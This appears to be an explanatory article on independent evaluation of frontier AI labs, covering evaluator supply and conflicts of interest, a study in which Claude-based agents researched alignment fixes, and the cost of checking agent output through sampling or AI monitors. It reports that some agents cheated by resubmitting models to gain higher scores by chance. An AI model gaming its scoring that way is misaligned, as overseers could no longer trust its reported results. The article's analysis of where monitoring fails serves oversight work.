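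Evaluators can reduce their workload by checking specific claims. Apollo's team at OpenAI will assess four, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control and that no model tried to do so during internal use. A small team can investigate four claims properly, but it may miss problems outside them.

Even a good investigation may change little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Evaluators' main power under these arrangements is to publish, which puts pressure on a developer only if customers, investors or governments react.

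### Are there enough qualified and independent people?

The supply of evaluators looks small, though nobody has counted them well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a film's claim that more than 20,000 people work on human-level AI and fewer than 200 focus on its safety. The safety figure is probably too low, since AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff. But the labs have had to share the available groups. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies have also had it investigate their security incidents.

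Funding is also a problem. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay for the evaluators' work. Evaluators paid by the labs have a reason to keep them happy. Funding from charities or governments would reduce that incentive, but evaluators would still need the labs' permission for access.

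Accenture has the staff and money to expand quickly, but Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Goodfire had a different kind of tie to OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

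Recruiting from the labs brings in skilled people, because someone who has trained a frontier model knows where to look for trouble. It can also weaken independence, since recruits may own shares in their old employer or hope to go back. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI's rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But AI methods can change within a year, so a two-year cooling-off period would keep the people with the most current knowledge of a lab from evaluating it.

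Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make an evaluator's job harder, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

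Compulsory audits would give evaluators more authority, but they would also require more evaluators. OpenAI's federal proposal builds on state laws such as California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, and would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Khan notes that no established body of certified assessors exists to do this. The auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which wouldn't show whether the framework is any good. She suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to assess, government assessment might be faster to set up than a private auditing industry, and more independent.

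Labs can expand their internal checks more quickly. Anthropic has moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, 25 times as many people as METR has there. Engineers who already know the company's systems can start almost immediately, but they still answer to its managers. Their work also differs from METR's, because a service can be secure and reliable even if its model deceives people.

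### What automated alignment researchers can do

If qualified people are scarce, AI agents might do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Two of the three have Anthropic affiliations. The researchers asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, inventing facts, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth).

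Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it. The scoring started from this formula:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

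A model that improves from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. A method that left one test unimproved therefore scored zero overall. The program also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

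For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. The average was 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

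Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing how they performed and the researchers could not. The agents' best method was also the best of about 150, so luck probably raised its score. The 28 researchers may not have been the strongest people in the field. A fairer test would let researchers run experiments for 48 hours too.

The agents are still cheaper than human researchers. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, excluding the chips for training. A researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours of work on one idea. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. Sharing findings seemed to help. Five agents that could read one another's findings closed 23.3% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 17.1% for five that couldn't, but each figure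 comes from a single run.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten failures.

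The agents did well where someone had already defined the problem and built a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. That could free experienced researchers from running experiments, but it does not address failures that nobody has noticed. The agents also needed supervision. Of 1,601 proposed methods, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, though none of these became a reported result.

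### Who checks the results?

The agents in this study already produced more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results. Other AI systems compared the paper with the code.

Suppose a lab runs 30,000 agents that each produce one result an hour, and a person can check ten results an hour. Checking every result would require 3,000 people working at any time. Since agents run all 168 hours of the week and a person works 40, the lab would need 12,600 checkers, about as many people as OpenAI and Anthropic together employed in March 2026.

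Better tools would reduce that number. AISI has released software called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to look at closely. If such tools doubled a checker's speed, the lab would still need 6,300 people, far more than it could hire.

The lab could instead check a random sample. At 1%, people would check 300 results an hour, which would take 30 people on shift at any time, or 126 employees in total. Suppose one result in 1,000 has a serious flaw that a checker would recognise. The agents would produce about 5,000 flawed results a week, and the checkers would see about 50 of them. The lab could use those 50 to estimate how common the flaws are, but the other 99% of flawed results would go unchecked.

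Sampling is therefore good enough for flaws that do harm only when they accumulate, such as small errors in routine code, but it is a poor defence against a flaw that could cause a disaster on its own. The lab could check every result that affects security or the next model's training and sample the rest, as long as it can tell in advance which results those are.

It could also have an AI system check everything and pass suspicious results to people. Suppose the checker catches 90% of the flawed results and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. People would then have about 630 results an hour to review, which would keep 63 of them busy at any time. They could catch 27 of the 30 flawed results that the agents produce each hour.

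That calculation assumes that the checker doesn't share the agents' mistakes. If half the flaws come from a misunderstanding the checker shares, and it misses all of those, it catches only 13 or 14 of the 30. The lab might still believe the rate was 90% if it had tested the checker only on flaws it could recognise.

An AI checker from another company might miss different mistakes, but the lab can't assume so. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same research mistakes as Claude Opus 4.8. The lab could also have people check a random sample of the results the AI checker passed. A 1% sample would require about 29 more people working at any one time and would reveal many shared mistakes, provided people recognised them.

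Copying teams may not always expand oversight. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear-cut way to judge the answer, and that both people and agents can miss systematic errors in such work. A lab could then become confident that its next model was safe because of a large body of convincing research that contained the same mistake, even if no agent tried to deceive anyone. Adding human checkers would help little if they found the same wrong answer convincing.
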